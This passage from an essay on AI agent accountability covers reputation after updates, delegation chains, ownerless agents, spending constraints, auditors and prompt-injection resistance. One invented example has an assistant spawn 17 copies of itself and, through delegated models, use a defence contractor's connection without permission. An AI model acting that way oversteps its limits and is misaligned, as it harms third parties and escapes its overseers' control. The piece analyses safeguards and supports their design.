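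These rules don't determine how much of the old record a receiver should still believe. The number of words or weights that changed is a poor guide, because a longer set of instructions might leave delivery forecasts unchanged, while one added sentence could tell the agent to favour its operator's products. Testing the old and new versions is better, but it takes many questions to find a small difference. If the old version was wrong 1% of the time and the new one is wrong 3% of the time, a tester needs about 770 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the test may not show how the new version behaves when a lie would be valuable.

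The operator shouldn't decide which changes reset an agent's reputation, because it would want to keep a good record after every change and erase a bad one with a trivial update. Linking the agent's new identifier to the old one prevents that erasure, because receivers can still see the bad record. They could treat a good record as out of date until the new version has passed some tests, and a bad record as relevant until the operator shows that it has fixed the fault. The operator's own record should carry over after every change, since it shows how past updates turned out.

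### Chains of delegation and agents without owners

Agents often pass work to other agents, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. In an invented example from Arbel and colleagues, a user asks Claude to speed up a home internet connection. Claude creates 17 copies of itself, consults an OpenAI model and uses several small open models, some of which consult an outside mapping service. The network ends up using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The log lists an agent that approved one of the routes, but nobody claims that agent, and the small models no longer exist.

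A report becomes harder to trace each time it changes hands. If a false report changes hands five times before it reaches the receiver, and each handover has a 90% chance of leaving a usable record, investigators can trace it to its origin only 59% of the time. That alone lowers a limit of 3.8 to 2.2. Sharing the penalty weakens deterrence further. If five operators split a penalty of 50 and one lie in five is discovered, each is deterred only from lies worth up to 2, compared with 10 if the liar had to pay the full penalty.

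One reply is to keep better records. Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* describes a chain in which each step carries a signature, grants no more authority than the step before, and leads back to a human's pseudonym. An A-corp's tokens would create a similar trail. These methods work only if every agent in the chain uses them. In the system that Chan and colleagues propose, a user can break the links between instances by copying text from one session into another.

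Another reply is to hold whoever delivers the report responsible for all of it, as a news outlet is for its unnamed sources. The receiver then has to identify only one party. That party can demand bonds or records from the agents it relied on, and it usually knows more about them than the receiver does. This seems the more practical solution for sources, because it doesn't require a complete trail. But the party delivering the report may be a small company that can't pay.

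Neither reply works for an agent with no owner. Anyone can run a model whose weights are public, and people who expect to be blamed for an agent's actions have a reason to hide their connection to it. Chan and colleagues suggest that online services could admit agents without IDs but limit how much they can do. People might lend their IDs to such agents, but they would risk lasting damage to their own reputations.

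Arbel and colleagues would go further and eventually require AI agents to use registered A-corps for significant public actions. Businesses that failed to check an agent's credentials could share liability for the harm it caused. They doubt that customers' demands would be enough, because some businesses prefer not to know who they are dealing with. Some people harmed by AI, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, also never had a chance to choose a reputable agent.

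Such rules can keep ownerless agents out of banks and marketplaces but can't stop them from making claims. A receiver can treat these claims as newsrooms treat tips from strangers, by looking for other evidence before acting on them.

### Constraining agents in advance

Hu and colleagues would rather constrain and monitor agents in advance than punish them afterwards. For example, a company can set a spending limit, require a person to approve large payments, or make an agent's changes to a database easy to undo. Chan and colleagues compare such measures to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make roads safer in a different way from training drivers.

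Unlike reputation, constraints apply to an agent's first action and its last, and they don't depend on whether the agent cares about its future or keeps the same configuration. If a purchasing agent can spend only $100, a supplier's lie can't make it spend $1,000. Constraints are therefore the better choice when the danger is an action that someone can specify and block beforehand.

Controls on what an agent can do are less useful against false reports. A program can block a payment above a limit, but it can't block a false delivery date unless it can find out the true one. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, its approach achieved almost perfect resistance to prompt injection in standard tests, because text planted by an attacker couldn't expand what an agent was authorised to do. Such text might still change what the agent tells its user. Some mistakes also can't be undone.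 A company can reverse a wrong entry in its accounts, but a voter who was told the wrong registration deadline can't go back and meet the real one.

A receiver that can't check a report in time has to decide which agents to believe. Constraints can make that decision matter less by requiring a second source or limiting how much the receiver can risk on one report. Within those limits, the records of each agent and its operator help the receiver choose between sources, and the operator has a reason to correct faults because it could lose business.

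Constraints also add parties that the receiver has to trust. In one example from Chan and colleagues, an auditor searches an agent's history for signs of prompt injection and adds a certificate to its ID. The receiver can't see the history, so it has to rely on the auditor. If the agent's operator pays for the audit, the auditor may get more business by being lenient. But an auditor can keep the same name for decades, and receivers can compare its certificates with what the agents later did. It can also post a bond large enough that losing it would matter.
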